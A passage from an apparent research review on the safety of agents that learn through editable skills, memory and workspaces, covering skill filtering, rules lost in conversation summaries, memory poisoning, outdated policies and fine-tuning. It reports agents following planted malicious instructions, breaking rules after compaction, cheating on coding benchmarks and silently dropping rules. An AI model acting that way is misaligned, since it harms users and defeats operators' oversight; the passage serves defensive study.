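Completion gates are not the only cause, since AutoSkill learns from every task and still carried harm into the new session. SkillOpt caused no harm in the new session. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the agent on OpenClaw never retrieving SkillOpt's unsafe skills, but their appendix states that SkillOpt loads its single skill file into every task. If the appendix is right, later edits had probably removed the unsafe text. Each agent also had only 75 tasks in new sessions. If the true rate of harm were 4 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, since $0.96^{75}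 \approx 0.05$.

### Filtering skills, and what it costs

Mao and colleagues also tested their own safeguard, SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them, without adding text. When the agent later searches for skills, SafeEvolve ranks them by estimated usefulness minus risk. It retires skills that become linked to harmful outcomes. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks.

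The table compares these with other safeguards on OpenClaw, with results averaged over AutoSkill and EvoSkill. "Usefulness only" has the same controls as SafeEvolve but receives no safety information. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for OpenClaw. All figures are percentages of tasks in the new session.

| Safeguard | Loaded an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the legitimate work |
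|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

Agents using SafeEvolve caused harm least often, but they completed 12.7 points less of their legitimate work. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss. SecureClaw did better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and usefulness, although the difference in harm is tiny. Each row covers 150 tasks, and agents caused harm in six with SafeEvolve, seven with SecureClaw and eight with SafeEvolve-UP. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that agents using it loaded far fewer unsafe skills.

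Much of the drop in completed legitimate work comes from retiring skills. Without that feature, completion of legitimate work rose from 40.7 to 60.7 percent, while harm rose only from 4.0 to 5.3 percent. None of these safeguards did much to stop agents from completing the original harmful requests. Agents completed 70.4 percent of them with no safeguard and 66.0 percent with SafeEvolve.

### Rules lost when an agent shortens its memory

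An agent can also become less safe by losing text during compaction, when a summary replaces a long conversation. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 unusual project rules in an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where the default is three. They then summarised it repeatedly, adding more work between rounds. The model retained 91 percent of the rules after one round, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three. It fell back on common defaults without reporting that anything was missing.

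Their figure of 60 percent for lost facts is less reliable, and the true loss was probably well above that. They compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters and tested the model on 20 of them. The model answered 40 percent correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest. But the summary could not plausibly have held 40 percent of all the facts, because that would be 800 facts in fewer than four characters each. In another of their tests, the same model recalled nothing after much milder compression.

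In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break rules that summaries leave out. Seven models each had a rule in their context, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break it. None broke the rule while the full conversation was visible. After one round of summarising, they broke it in 30 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent when no rule had been stated. Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing passwords.

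Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules 7 percent of the time when it used its own summary and 53 percent when it used one written by DeepSeek's model, though each figure comes from only 15 trials. Putting the rule back into the context after every summary reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, which the harness didn't summarise, were also safe.

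*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in long programming tasks. Agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. However, forgotten rules can't explain why the cheating started, because it began before the first summary.

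Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries omitted 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, whereas a rule the user mentioned once exists only in the conversation. Keeping the rule in a workspace file that the harness reloads can help, because the rule then no longer depends on the summary, but the agent can still lose it by condensing the file.

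### Malicious and outdated memories

Agents also store things they read, including text written to mislead them. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested five memory systems on series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They put a malicious instruction once in material the agent read during the first task, then let it continue with normal work. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instruction in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers adapted the wording to each system, the range was 9 to 46 percent.

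A memory that already held about 50 ordinary conversations gave some protection, because searches had more entries to return besides the malicious one. In that test, which mixed different kinds of work, agents followed the malicious entry's instruction in at most 5 percent of later tasks. With one memory system, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 percent of the task series.

An entry can also do harm just by being out of date. Many memory systems keep a history by marking old entries as invalid instead of deleting them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored an old company policy along with the one that had replaced it. In two configurations, searches still returned the old policy and ranked it above the new one, and agents took an unsafe action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. The memory system in one of these configurations, mem0,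 returned the old policy only because the researchers had turned off its default filter.

Telling the agent to ignore outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out invalid entries before the agent saw them lowered it to zero, but a filter works only if those entries have been marked as invalid. When the researchers stated the policy change in ordinary text and left the memory systems to detect it, three of the five never marked the old policy as invalid.

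### Fine-tuning can weaken safety too

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so these results don't make it the safer choice. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data also weakened safety, though less severely, which resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding about notes from harmless tasks. Whether through notes or fine-tuning, a model that learns from examples of completing tasks may become less likely to refuse.

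These experiments don't show whether learning in a workspace or in the weights does more damage, because they used different models, examples and tests. A useful comparison would give the same harmless experience to two copies of one model, to one as notes and to the other as training data, then measure each copy's usefulness and its response to dangerous requests. Recovery is easier with a workspace, at least in principle, because an operator can remove one bad note and keep the rest, whereas returning to an old checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since.

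### Safeguards for workspace edits

A simple precaution is to let an agent write to its long-term workspace only after it finishes a task, so that it can't change its own rules halfway through and the operator has a natural point to check the edit. But malicious instructions still got into all five memory systems in Yang and colleagues' experiments, even though those systems wrote only after a session ended. The check matters more than the timing. When Mao and colleagues removed the part of SafeEvolve that deletes unsafe passages as the agent writes a skill, harm in the new session rose from 4.0 to 7.3 percent.

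Each entry should also have a record of its source so that an operator can find other entries from the same web page or conversation. The record has to include indirect sources. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent that followed a malicious instruction sometimes stored an account of what it had done, which created a new entry that appeared to come from the agent itself. In one memory system, A-MEM, 63 percent of the later tasks that retrieved the adapted instruction also retrieved at least one of these new entries. An operator also can't use source records to identify an outdated policy, because the policy came from a trusted source.

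Versioning and rollback let an operator restore an earlier state. DreamTeam's harness didn't do this when a replay failed. Removing only the original malicious entry would leave the entries derived from it in place, so a rollback has to cover those too. The rollback also has to affect what the agent retrieves. Shen and colleagues ran mem0 twice on the same data and changed only the setting that hides expired entries. With the setting off, agents began to act unsafely in 39 of 81 combinations of model and scenario. None of these studies tested a complete rollback after an attack, so the evidence supports the parts of the procedure more than the whole.

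Rules that the agent must always follow belong in a file that the agent can't edit and the harness reloads after every summary. Chen's results support reloading it. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a written rule isn't enough, since agents sometimes followed an outdated policy even when the system prompt prohibited the action. For actions such as deleting backups or transferring money, the harness should therefore enforce the rule in code.

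Safety needs tests separate from the score used to decide which edits to keep. These tests should include dangerous requests, to see whether the agent still refuses them, and ordinary tasks in a new session, to see whether it does harm that nobody requested. Running the same tests with the starting workspace would show how much of any change came from the edits. An operator would have to repeat the tests as the workspace grows. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents after every 20 steps of learning, and unsafe behaviour had already risen sharply in the early rounds.
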